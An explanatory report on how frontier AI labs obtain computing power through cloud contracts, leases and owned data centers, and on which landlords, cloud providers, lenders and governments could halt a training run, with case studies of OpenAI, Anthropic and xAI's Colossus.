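# AI labs' own data centers and who can still cut off their computing power

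## What a training run depends on, and what counts as control over it

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI, which now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. A lab creates a model in a training run, which usually lasts weeks or months. Many thousands of linked AI chips process a very large body of text and other data while software adjusts the model's internal numbers. Engineers call the computing power this requires "compute". Running the finished model for users, known as inference, requires additional compute.

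Most labs have rented this computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI developers often buy access to other companies' machines, a service usually called cloud computing, because data centers have high upfront costs and large operators benefit from economies of scale. A few very large companies, called hyperscalers, own most of the machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

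A cloud provider can refuse a customer or cut one off, and Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use this ability to enforce rules on AI development. If a lab was training a model that others had good reason to fear, its provider could in principle stop the run. Labs are now moving some of their work to data centers that they own or that other companies build and lease to them. More outsiders therefore have some influence over the machines, including landlords, guarantors, lenders, chip makers and electricity suppliers. Whether any of them could interrupt a training run depends on what it supplies and what its contract allows.

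### The layers of a data center

The industry measures a data center by the electrical power it draws, in megawatts or, for the largest campuses, gigawatts (a thousand megawatts). Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion. That is five times the cost of the paper's example of a 200-megawatt training campus, which needs $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for the power connection and $5.6 billion for IT equipment. IT equipment is roughly two-thirds of the total at either size.

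The land and building may belong to the lab, its parent company, a cloud provider, a property developer or an investment fund. On a leased site, the landlord commonly supplies the "shell and core" (the structure and its basic systems), and the tenant pays for the computers. The *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* from JLL, a real-estate firm, forecasts an average shell and core cost of $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for the building.

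Electricity reaches the site through high-voltage lines and a substation. A utility usually owns the lines. The power plant may belong to the utility, the developer or a company that runs gas turbines on the site for a single customer. In the March 2026 draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh notes that grid capacity and permits can take several years to secure. Training does not require quick responses to users, so developers can build the campus wherever they find power, even far from any city.

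The chips sit in racks, which are tall cabinets of servers. An ordinary rack often draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, while one of Nvidia's current AI racks, with 72 chips, draws about 142 kilowatts. In Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt example, cooling and other overheads take a sixth of the power, and the rest feeds about 1,170 racks, or some 84,000 chips. A training run also needs high-speed networking to connect the chips so that they can work on one calculation together. The chips and networking may belong to the lab, to a cloud provider or to a financing company that leases them out.

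The site also needs staff to keep it running. Technicians replace failed parts and maintain the cooling, while administrators decide which accounts can log in and which jobs start. They may work for the lab, the cloud provider or a contractor that owns nothing on the site. An administrator can lock a user out remotely.

Training runs also depend on money. Capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections above $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the five companies' operating cash flow for the first time. Banks, private credit funds and bond investors supply much of the difference. A loan may give them a claim on the building, the chips or the rent, though they do not run the machines.

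A supplier's share of a data center's costs is a poor guide to how much control that supplier has. Epoch AI estimated that a data center with one gigawatt of IT equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price of buildings and machines spread over their working lives. On the model's inputs (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, machines at 71% of capacity, 14% extra for cooling and other overheads), electricity comes to roughly $0.6 billion, or 7% of the total, but the site can't compute anything without it.

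Different organizations supply different parts of a single campus at a former uranium-processing plant in Pike County, Ohio. According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, SB Energy, a unit of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data center infrastructure. The US Department of Energy is involved in the real estate, and the utility AEP Ohio is developing the transmission lines. Nvidia supplies the computing equipment and backs a large part of the land, power and buildings with its own credit. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that SB Energy also plans a $33 billion power plant for the site. OpenAI will use the campus under a 20-year lease.

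### Four ways for a lab to hold computing power

Labs combine these layers in many ways, but most deals come close to one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Building | Chips | Who runs the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand cloud | Cloud provider or its landlord | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, for many customers |
| Dedicated cluster run by a cloud provider | Cloud provider or its landlord | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, for one lab |
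| Leased building with servers the lab controls | Landlord | The lab, or a company that leases chips to it | The lab, or a contractor working for it |
| Owned compute | The lab or its parent | The lab or its parent | The lab or its parent |

A lab using on-demand cloud rents servers by the hour or month, alongside the provider's other customers. This suits experiments, but a frontier training run needs a large block of linked chips from start to finish, and a lab cannot count on finding one at short notice.

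A dedicated cluster, such as the one Amazon built for Anthropic under Project Rainier, reserves a block of chips for one lab. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the project's Indiana campus had about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal in computing power to some 470,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and presumes that Anthropic was the only or main user. Anthropic depends on Amazon because Amazon owns the machines. Amazon also depends on Anthropic, which is by far the largest outside customer for Trainium chips, because it would struggle to find another tenant of that size.

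In a leased building, the landlord maintains the building and usually the cooling and power equipment, while the lab controls the servers. The landlord can block entry or cut the power but can't log in to the servers. *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to build and operate an AI facility with Nvidia equipment at the Ohio campus. Deutscher writes that SB Energy will operate the campus. Both can be right if SB Energy runs the physical plant and OpenAI runs the computers. The difference matters a good deal in determining who could halt a training run.

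A lab owns its compute when the lab or its parent company holds title to both the chips and the buildings. Google DeepMind mostly uses machines that Google owns. Among stand-alone labs, Epoch AI found only one that owned most of its computing power, which was xAI before SpaceX took it over. The best-known xAI site is Colossus in Memphis. Even xAI shared ownership of some of its data centers with outside investors. An owner can also pledge its chips as security for a loan, and it still depends on a supplier for electricity.

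When journalists write that a lab is getting "its own" data centers, they often mean a dedicated cluster or a leased building. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) ran under a headline that said Anthropic would "set up its own data centers". Under the plan, called Anthropic Direct, other companies secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases what it needs from them. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had committed roughly $321.4 billion to leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 million a megawatt, $482 million would pay for about 12 megawatts, while Anthropic was using roughly 1,400 megawatts at the end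 of 2025.

Meta's Hyperion project is a similar case with a richer tenant. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Meta sold 80% of the equity to the investment firm Blue Owl, and the resulting joint venture borrowed $27 billion toward a cost of about $30 billion. The deal runs through special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), companies that exist for a single transaction. Meta will be the only tenant, on five successive four-year leases from 2029. At each renewal it may leave part or all of the site if it makes up any shortfall against a guaranteed sale value. Most people would still call Hyperion Meta's data center. Epoch AI does much the same in its ownership figures, but warns that it assigns ownership informally, without legal or financial criteria.

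The word "secure" can also describe either renting or owning. OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to "secure" about 8 gigawatts in Ohio, where it would be a tenant. Global Data Center Hub's *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (2026) suggests asking which layer each company in such a story owns. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far owned very little. Epoch AI wrote that, as of September 2026, their cloud partners owned virtually all of the capacity they used.

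A lab can also use chips without fully controlling them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models on their own platforms for their own customers. Anthropic pays for the chips that do this work, roughly a tenth of its total by Epoch AI's estimate, but may be unable to switch them to research.

### Leverage, votes and government orders

Leverage here means an outside party's ability to stop, slow or set conditions on a lab's computing by refusing or withdrawing something the lab needs. It comes mostly from contracts and from owning property. Two other kinds of power over a lab are easy to confuse with it.

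Shareholders can influence a lab through their votes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all put significant money into Anthropic, but that investment does not seem to be the source of their influence. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, a company that the founders control will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, can generally elect the majority of the board. A separate class of stock with no votes belongs mainly to strategic business partners. A supplier could therefore hold billions of dollars of Anthropic's shares and have no vote on a training run, but still be able to switch off the servers under its supply contract.

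Governments can order a lab to stop, or order its supplier to stop serving it. Heim and colleagues had the second approach in mind when they described cloud providers as intermediaries that keep records, check what customers are doing and, in some cases, restrict access for those who break the rules. A provider that cuts off a lab under such an order is carrying out a public decision. Its own wishes hardly matter, and its contract might not have allowed the step otherwise. In practice, government authority and the provider's control are connected, because a government can act faster through a company that already operates the machines.

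Five questions bring out how much leverage a party has.

1. Does it hold a right to act? Physical ability is not enough. A landlord that shuts off the power without a right to do so is breaking its own contract, and a court may order it to turn the power back on.

2. What event triggers the right? It may be a missed payment, insolvency or a forbidden use. Some rights need no breach at all: either side may end SpaceX's supply of computing power to Anthropic on 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus text that Willison (2026) quoted.

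3. How fast does it bite? A blocked login can halt a run within minutes. A long notice period may leave time to finish it, and a refusal to sell next year's chips does nothing to a run already under way.

4. Can the lab find a substitute? At the end of 2025 only 1% of North American data center capacity stood vacant, and customers had already committed to 92% of what was under construction, as Batson (2026), in *North America Data Center Report*, found. Anthropic arranges its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead. It has also spent years on software that spreads work over four families of chips and several providers, so the loss of one supplier need not stop the whole company, though it could still end a run on that supplier's machines.

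5. Would the party want to use the right? Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors all at once. Forlini reports Anthropic's own warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". That is a motive to withhold capacity, but it has nothing to do with whether a model is safe.

### A tenant that pays on time

Suppose a landlord owns a 200-megawatt building and its power connection, worth $2.6 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. The landlord has borrowed 80% of that sum, the top of the range Van Nieuwerburgh considers likely for such buildings. At 6.58%, the yield on Hyperion's bonds, the landlord owes about $137 million a year in interest. A lab leases the whole building, installs $5.6 billion of its own servers and pays its rent on time. The lab then starts training a model that the landlord considers reckless.

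Suppose the lease lists three events of default, meaning breaches that allow the landlord to use its remedies: unpaid rent, lapsed insurance and insolvency. None has happened, so the landlord has no right to act. It could still cut the power and stop the run immediately, but the lab could go to court to have the power restored and claim for its losses. The lab would find it very hard to rehouse 1,170 racks in a market with 1% vacancy, but that doesn't give the landlord a right to interrupt the run. The landlord also has little reason to do so, since the lab's rent pays the interest. The low vacancy might help it find a new tenant, but the lab's servers would have to be removed first.

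The result depends on the wording of the lease. If it forbids unlawful use, the landlord still has no right to act against the training unless a legislature bans it. If it lets either side leave on 90 days' notice, the landlord can end the lease because it objects to the training. The lab would then have three months to finish the run or move it. Before giving notice, the landlord would have to weigh its objection against the risk of an empty building and $137 million a year in interest.

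## What a cloud provider can do to a lab, and how that power has weakened

A cloud provider can stop a training run by closing the lab's account. The provider's standard contract gives it many more grounds to act than a typical lease gives a landlord.

The three largest cloud providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, all publish standard terms. A frontier lab negotiates its own contract, which is usually confidential and can replace the standard wording. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a page that tracks changes to companies' terms, advises Google's customers to check whether their own agreements add notice periods or time to fix a breach. The published terms therefore show what a provider asks for when it writes the contract alone, and a lab that spends billions of dollars a year has probably negotiated better ones.

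### Levers in the standard terms

The table compares AWS's customer agreement, updated in June (AWS, 2026), Google Cloud's terms of service, and Microsoft's published subscription agreement for Azure, dated March 2019.

| Lever | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension for a forbidden use | Immediately upon notice | 24 hours to correct it; at once in listed cases | Notice first, unless Microsoft sees a need to act at once |
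| Suspension for non-payment | Immediately upon notice | After any late payment | 30 days' notice |
| Termination after a breach | 30 days to fix it; at once if no fix is possible | 30 days to fix it | 60 days after a suspension, if the problem remains |
| Termination without a breach | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | No general right |

AWS's acceptable-use rules (2021) forbid customers to use its services "to threaten, incite, promote, or actively encourage violence, terrorism, or other serious harm". Microsoft's *For Online Services* forbids unlawful use, unauthorized access to other people's systems and the distribution of malware, among other things. A lab does not break any of these rules merely by training a very capable model.

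Google and Microsoft do restrict one kind of computation, however, by barring customers from mining cryptocurrency without the provider's written approval. Either company could write a similar clause for training runs above a certain size. AWS can change its standard agreement by posting a new version, and material changes to Google's terms usually take effect after 30 days. A lab with a negotiated contract would probably have to agree to the new clause.

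The fastest way for a cloud provider to cut off a lab is to suspend its account. AWS may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". AWS could rely on that clause if a model in training broke into another company's computers. It would have a weaker case if the concern were that a model might help someone build a weapon a year later, although it may also suspend a customer whose use could expose AWS or anyone else to legal liability.

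Google normally gives a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy. But it may suspend service immediately for a breach of a separate section on restrictions, and that section also forbids any use that violates the policy, so a customer can't count on the 24 hours. Microsoft promises to suspend only the "minimum necessary part" of a service.

Termination takes longer, but AWS and Google don't need a reason for it. Under the standard terms, either company could end the contract on 30 days' notice because it objected to a lab's plans, and a run with two months left would not finish. ConductAtlas reported that Google changed its cloud terms in September 2026 to allow immediate termination for a breach that the customer cannot repair.

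A lab could also lose its data. During training, it regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model from which it can resume. If it kept its only checkpoints with the cloud provider, it could lose months of work. After an ordinary 30-day termination, AWS leaves the customer's files in place for another 30 days and lets the customer collect them if it has paid its bills. AWS doesn't promise this when it terminates for a breach. Microsoft may delete a customer's data if the customer hasn't resolved a suspension within 60 days.

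The lab would also recover little money under these terms. AWS excludes liability for the unavailability of its services. Google excludes liability for lost revenue and caps most other damages at the previous 12 months' fees.

A provider can also decline to sell a lab more computing power. It need not give notice, because the standard terms do not oblige it to supply a larger cluster next year. Microsoft, for example, offers its services on an "as available" basis unless a particular offer provides otherwise. A refusal does not interrupt the current training run, but it can delay the next model, especially at a lab that must arrange capacity a year or more ahead.

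The provider may want the chips for its own models. Microsoft gained a stronger motive in 2026, when it began to offer its own frontier models, according to Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026). It could deliver every server it had promised to OpenAI and still give the newest servers to its own researchers.

A provider would have to know what a lab was doing before it could use any of these powers over a safety concern. AWS promises not to access customers' content except to run the service or comply with the law. Google reserves the right to review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible breach of its acceptable-use policy. Even without opening any files, a provider has billing records and basic data about how its hardware is working. Heim and colleagues concluded that this is probably enough to distinguish a large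 training run from inference and to estimate how much computation it has used. The provider could not tell from this information what the training data contained, whether the lab ran a particular safety test, or whether the model was dangerous.

### The 2024 proposal to use cloud providers as enforcers

In their case for enforcing AI rules through cloud providers, Heim and colleagues compared the providers with banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and help prevent illegal transfers. In their proposal a provider would have four roles:

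- **Securer:** it protects the lab's models and data from theft.
- **Record keeper:** it stores information about who used its machines and how much.
- **Verifier:** it checks the lab's statements against that information.
- **Enforcer:** it restricts a lab that breaks the rules.

Suppose a law requires labs to notify the government before any training run above a certain size. A lab tells its cloud provider that it is training several small models, each below the limit. The provider checks this against the lab's usage. If the usage looks like one large run, the provider reports the discrepancy, and it can reduce the lab's capacity or stop the job while a regulator investigates. It could also refuse to start any large run until the lab proves that it has notified the government.

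Heim and colleagues judged that providers could easily close an account, since they already do so. Stopping a particular model was harder, because a provider could not identify it without seeing the customer's code or data. They also favored further work on confidential computing, a set of techniques that prevent the provider from reading what runs on its machines. This would protect the lab's secrets, but the provider would depend more on whatever the lab chose to prove about what it was running.

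The proposal needed laws that did not exist. Its main example of existing authority was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. The order required developers to report very large training runs, initially those above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It gave no one explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later, and its enforcement powers over cloud providers did not cover American developers. Heim and colleagues called for new authority to halt training runs, with formal rules on who could use computing power at that scale and a way for labs to appeal. They had hoped to build on the order, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

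They did consider labs that own their data centers. They defined compute providers to include companies such as Meta that run machines for their own use, so that a lab could not escape the rules by describing its work as internal. But they recognized that a firm would be poor at enforcing rules against itself, and they saw "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners. They suggested outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licenses for the providers.

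So the proposal could cover owned compute only if a law applied directly to the owner. When a lab moves from rented servers to its own, it no longer depends on a cloud provider, the one outsider that could, without waiting for a government, refuse to run its job. Heim and colleagues' doubts about close partners also applied to the most important rental arrangements of the time. They named OpenAI's ties with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon as examples.

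### How OpenAI loosened Microsoft's hold

Microsoft once had more power over OpenAI's computing than any cloud provider now has over a leading lab. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) traces the exclusive partnership to Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. While the partnership was exclusive, OpenAI could not use another cloud provider without Microsoft's consent, so Microsoft could hold back OpenAI's growth just by building too little computing capacity.

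In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power in exchange for a right of first refusal on new capacity. When OpenAI wanted more computing power, Microsoft had the first chance to supply it. If Microsoft declined, OpenAI could buy from a competitor. Microsoft kept some influence over where OpenAI trained its models, but it could no longer prevent the training by leaving OpenAI short of machines.

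Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal, which had given it a say over OpenAI's other suppliers, when OpenAI reorganized its ownership in October 2025. OpenAI also committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, according to Marketing Edge, which cites Reuters.

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with AWS, as index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* reports. AWS also became the only outside cloud allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for large businesses. This arrangement created legal tension with Microsoft, which still had exclusive rights over some of OpenAI's sales.

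The two companies settled the matter on April 27, 2026. Microsoft remained OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products would still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft was unable or unwilling to support them. But OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). Microsoft kept a license to OpenAI's models and other intellectual property through 2032, but the license was no longer exclusive.

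The 2025 changes did more to free OpenAI's training than the later April agreement, which mostly concerned customers and revenue. The April agreement still matters because a lab that can sell through several clouds has a better chance of surviving a dispute with one of them.

Microsoft had also come to depend on OpenAI. It recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including a share of OpenAI's own revenue, according to Prior (2026), in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. At the end of that year OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, about three months of that revenue. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributes roughly 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI. Microsoft could probably hurt OpenAI badly by cutting it off, but Microsoft would lose most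 of its AI revenue and might struggle to collect the debt.

### Anthropic's suppliers, investors and rivals

Anthropic spread its computing work among several suppliers. Its October 2026 prospectus lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its rivals and investors, as its main cloud suppliers.

Anthropic's prospectus, quoted by Forlini, lists as a business risk that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its operations and computing needs that "could inform their competitive strategies". A rival that saw a large order for next year's chips, for example, would learn something about the size of Anthropic's next model long before Anthropic announced it. Heim and colleagues, however, wanted providers to have this kind of information so that they could check whether labs obeyed the law.

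Two of these suppliers could also finance Anthropic's infrastructure. Forlini lists up to $20 billion of potential financing from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. If Anthropic uses this financing, a dispute with either company could affect Anthropic's access to both servers and credit.

Anthropic's software for spreading work over different chips makes each supplier easier to replace. It can send a job to Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, or graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. Engineers have to adapt programs to each family of chips, so a lab that had done this only for Trainium would need a lot of engineering before it could leave AWS, even if another provider had room. Anthropic has already done much of that work, and says the software also lowers its costs.

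The software does not give a lab spare chips, though. Suppose a lab has 40% of its computing power at one provider and 30% at each of two others. It is training its next model on nearly all of the first provider's machines when that provider suspends its account. The lab can keep serving customers with the remaining 60%, but those machines were already busy. To resume the training run, it must take capacity from its products or other research, copy the latest checkpoint to the new site and adapt the training program if the chips differ. That might take weeks. If the first provider held the only copy of the checkpoint, the lab might have to start the run again.

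A cloud provider could therefore still delay one model at a lab with several suppliers, but it would find it much harder to stop the lab from ever training that model, since another provider could take the work. Anthropic wants to reduce its dependence further through its leasing plan, Anthropic Direct.

### Have cloud companies used these levers over safety?

Microsoft and OpenAI's known disputes were about capacity, sales rights and money. Anthropic's warnings about its suppliers are about competition. None of this involves a cloud provider withholding servers because it thought a model was unsafe. Negotiations between labs and their suppliers are confidential, so a provider may have threatened to do this without the public knowing.

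General warnings about AI have not stopped cloud companies from working with AI labs. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Amazon, Google and Microsoft still supply it with computing power and have invested in it. They may believe that Anthropic manages the risk well, or that a competitor would take their place.

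When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft offered Altman and OpenAI's other employees jobs in a new AI research group. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to accept, and the board reinstated Altman within days. Because Microsoft could offer the employees computing power elsewhere, their threat to leave was believable and the board's decision was much harder to sustain, even though Microsoft did not cut off OpenAI's servers.

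Cloud providers have acted against other kinds of customers. In January 2021 AWS suspended Parler, a social network, over posts that encouraged violence, giving it little more than a day's notice. Parler went offline, and a federal judge declined to order AWS to restore its service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry after *The Guardian* reported that Israel was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had examined its own business records and had not read the customer's data.

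These cases are better evidence that providers can withdraw service than that they would withdraw it from a frontier lab. Parler was a small customer, and Microsoft withdrew only part of its service from the Israeli ministry. In both cases the provider could cite a specific harmful use that had already happened. A provider that wanted to stop a training run would usually be acting against one of its largest customers, based on a prediction about a model that did not yet exist.

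### Several clouds or owned machines

Buying from several clouds has so far weakened providers' leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic more than owning data centers has. Cloud partners still owned nearly all the capacity the two labs used in September 2026, so the labs' own data centers can't explain much of the change. OpenAI gained its freedom once it could take an order to another supplier if Microsoft declined it. Anthropic gained much of its freedom by preparing its software to run on different chips.

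Cloud providers lose more power over a lab when it owns its servers than when it rents from several clouds. If a lab rents from three clouds, each can still stop whatever the lab runs on that cloud's machines, but none of them can stop what runs on the lab's own servers. Google DeepMind and Meta are weak examples of cloud providers losing power, because their parent companies already owned many data centers. xAI is a better example because it could have rented most of its computing power but built much of it instead.

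If a lab used several clouds, a government with legal authority over all the providers could order them to stop serving it. Heim and colleagues noted that a lab might split a large run among providers to hide it, and proposed common reporting rules and careful information sharing to detect this. If the lab owned its servers, the government would have to order the lab itself to stop, with no independent provider to carry out the order or confirm that the lab had obeyed.

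### Bigger bills

Labs have committed much more money to the cloud than they had before. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure and its two agreements with AWS total $388 billion. The Azure commitment alone is more than ten times what Microsoft recorded from OpenAI in its 2026 financial year. Anthropic's commitments to all its computing suppliers also total hundreds of billions of dollars. Cloud providers would have more leverage than ever if it depended only on how much labs bought.

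A long contract commits the lab to pay, so the lab cannot easily leave. However, it probably also commits the provider to deliver for years, and the provider may have built data centers to fill the order. A lab would be unwise to sign such a contract if the provider could still leave for any reason on 30 days' notice. The bigger contracts may therefore give cloud providers less freedom to object to a training run than the standard terms would.

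Cloud commitments give providers more power over a lab that runs short of money. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and earned $11.6 billion in revenue. If its revenue fell by half and its computing spending stayed the same, the revenue would barely cover the computing bill. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own cloud commitments remain. If a lab missed a payment, a provider with a right to suspend service could offer it more time in exchange for new conditions. These could include limits on training, although a creditor would be more likely to ask for money or collateral.

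## A cluster the lab's own company built: Colossus in Memphis

xAI began as a cloud customer. Elon Musk founded the lab in 2023, and it trained its Grok 2 model on about 24,000 Nvidia chips that it rented from Oracle. For its next cluster, xAI decided to build. Musk wrote in July 2024 that the lab's fate depended on being faster than everyone else, so it needed "our own hands on the steering wheel". xAI put the new cluster, Colossus, in a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. No other stand-alone lab has come as close to owning its computing power, which makes Colossus the best test of how much outside control a lab can escape by building for itself.

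xAI brought the first part of Colossus online in 122 days, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The first part of a second site, Colossus II, took 91 days. SpaceX puts the usual time for a new 100-megawatt data center at about two years. xAI saved time by moving into existing industrial buildings.

Colossus started in September 2024 with about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In July 2025 Musk said it had 230,000 chips, including 30,000 newer GB200s, and that a first batch of 550,000 GB200s and GB300s would go to Colossus II. SpaceX now usually reports electrical power instead. In early June 2026 it reported about 1.0 gigawatt for the two sites combined. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX's computing capacity reached 1.4 gigawatts in the second quarter, up from 0.4 a year earlier. At the ratio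 in Van Nieuwerburgh's example, 1.4 gigawatts would run nearly 590,000 of Nvidia's current chips. The actual number may be higher, because the older chips at the first site use less power each.

### Who holds each layer

SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Musk controlled both companies, so he remained in charge of the machines, but the merger changed which company backed xAI's debts.

| Layer | Before the merger | Since the merger |
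|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Mainly xAI's subsidiaries | The same subsidiaries, now part of SpaceX |
| Chips | Mostly xAI, partly a vehicle run by the investment firm Valor | SpaceX and Valor's vehicles |
| Operation | xAI | SpaceX |

The first site is on Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis. Colossus II has facilities on Tulane Road in Memphis and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI bought the Tulane Road property, a warehouse of about a million square feet, in March 2025. In its prospectus, SpaceX says Colossus II belongs to CTC, one of the subsidiaries that came with xAI.

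SpaceX also states that it "own[s] and operate[s]" both clusters. The claim to operate them matters more for stopping a training run, because it means no outside administrator can lock SpaceX out of the servers. SpaceX leases a large share of the chips, so its claim of ownership needs qualification.

The board of SpaceX, the new parent, includes an executive from a rival lab's owner. Donald Harrison, who runs partnerships and corporate development at Google, has been a director since 2015. He can object to a training run but can't block it, because Musk was due to hold about 82% of the votes after the listing, and the class of shares he dominates elects most of the board.

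### How Valor's vehicles supply the chips

Valor Equity Partners is an investment firm with a long connection to Musk's companies. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, has sat on SpaceX's board since 2010. Valor sets up a special-purpose vehicle for each chip purchase. Investors put in part of the price and lenders provide the rest. The vehicle buys the chips and leases them to a SpaceX subsidiary, which installs and runs them. The rent repays the lenders first and then the investors. The investors' vehicle still owns the chips when the lease ends.

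The leases are triple-net, so SpaceX pays for maintenance, insurance and taxes on top of the rent. Valor collects rent on machines that another company operates, so it does not need technicians at the site or access to the software.

News reports in October 2025 described a plan to raise about $20 billion this way. In January 2026, Apollo, a large investment manager, announced that its funds had led $3.5 billion of financing for a $5.4 billion purchase by Valor's chip fund (Apollo, 2026). Nvidia had also invested in the fund, so it helped pay for its own products. Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary of terms for investors, describes a second purchase of the same size in February.

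| | Total | Debt | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan reported in October 2025 | About $20 billion | Up to $12.5 billion | About $7.5 billion |
| Purchase announced in January 2026 | $5.4 billion | $3.5 billion | About $1.9 billion |
| Purchase of February 2026 | $5.4 billion | $3.5 billion | $1.9 billion |

The two purchases are probably installments of the $20 billion plan. Longport's *PE giant Apollo provides $3 billion in financing to purchase NVIDIA chips*, which relays reporting by The Information, describes the second vehicle as part of a larger Valor financing effort. The share of debt is also consistent, at a little under two-thirds of the total in each case.

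SpaceX's prospectus discloses a third lease. Over their full terms, the three leases require payments of $6.99 billion, $6.63 billion and $6.59 billion, or $20.2 billion in all. This total is rent, which includes interest and the investors' return, whereas the $20 billion plan was a target for money to buy chips. If the third purchase was about as large as the others, Valor has spent roughly $16 billion on equipment for Colossus.

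At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, $16 billion buys the IT equipment for about 580 megawatts. That would be about 40% of SpaceX's 1.4 gigawatts, assuming all of it was running by the summer. So SpaceX probably owns most of its computing power, but it would lose a large share without the leased chips.

### What it means to own a chip

SpaceX records some of the leased equipment as its own. In November 2025 CTC sold AI equipment and immediately leased it back. Under accounting rules, such a deal is not a sale if the seller keeps most of the equipment's use and value through the lease, so the equipment stayed on the balance sheet and the money CTC received was recorded as a debt.

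This was probably the first Valor purchase. At the end of 2025, the debt was $4.5 billion and xAI's subsidiaries had paid Valor $885 million. These amounts add up to $5.4 billion, the price of the purchase that Apollo announced in January. SpaceX, X and xAI had bought servers and networking equipment worth $22.7 billion by then, so the deal covered about a quarter of that equipment by value.

An accountant can therefore list a chip as SpaceX's even though a court would treat Valor's vehicle as its legal owner. That ownership could affect a training run only if SpaceX defaults. Until then, the lease lets SpaceX use the chip, and SpaceX's staff control it just as they control the chips the company bought.

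Legal title to servers can also give the owner very little control over them. In 2024 one of the companies that now make up SpaceX sold $700 million of servers to an unnamed municipality and leased them back to reduce its property tax. The municipality paid by issuing bonds to the company, and the rent and bond payments cancel out. The municipality presumably has no say in what the servers compute.

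### If the rent stopped

Apollo's two descriptions of the deals do not list the leases' events of default, but equipment leases usually follow a common pattern. If SpaceX's subsidiary missed a payment, it would probably have a short period to catch up. The vehicle could then demand the money from the guarantor, which is either SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries. If the guarantor did not pay either, the vehicle could end the lease, take back its chips and claim the unpaid rent.

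The lenders have a first lien on the second vehicle, meaning the first claim on its assets if it can't repay them. If the rent stopped and the vehicle defaulted on its debt, the lenders could take control of the chips, sell them, or lease them to someone else.

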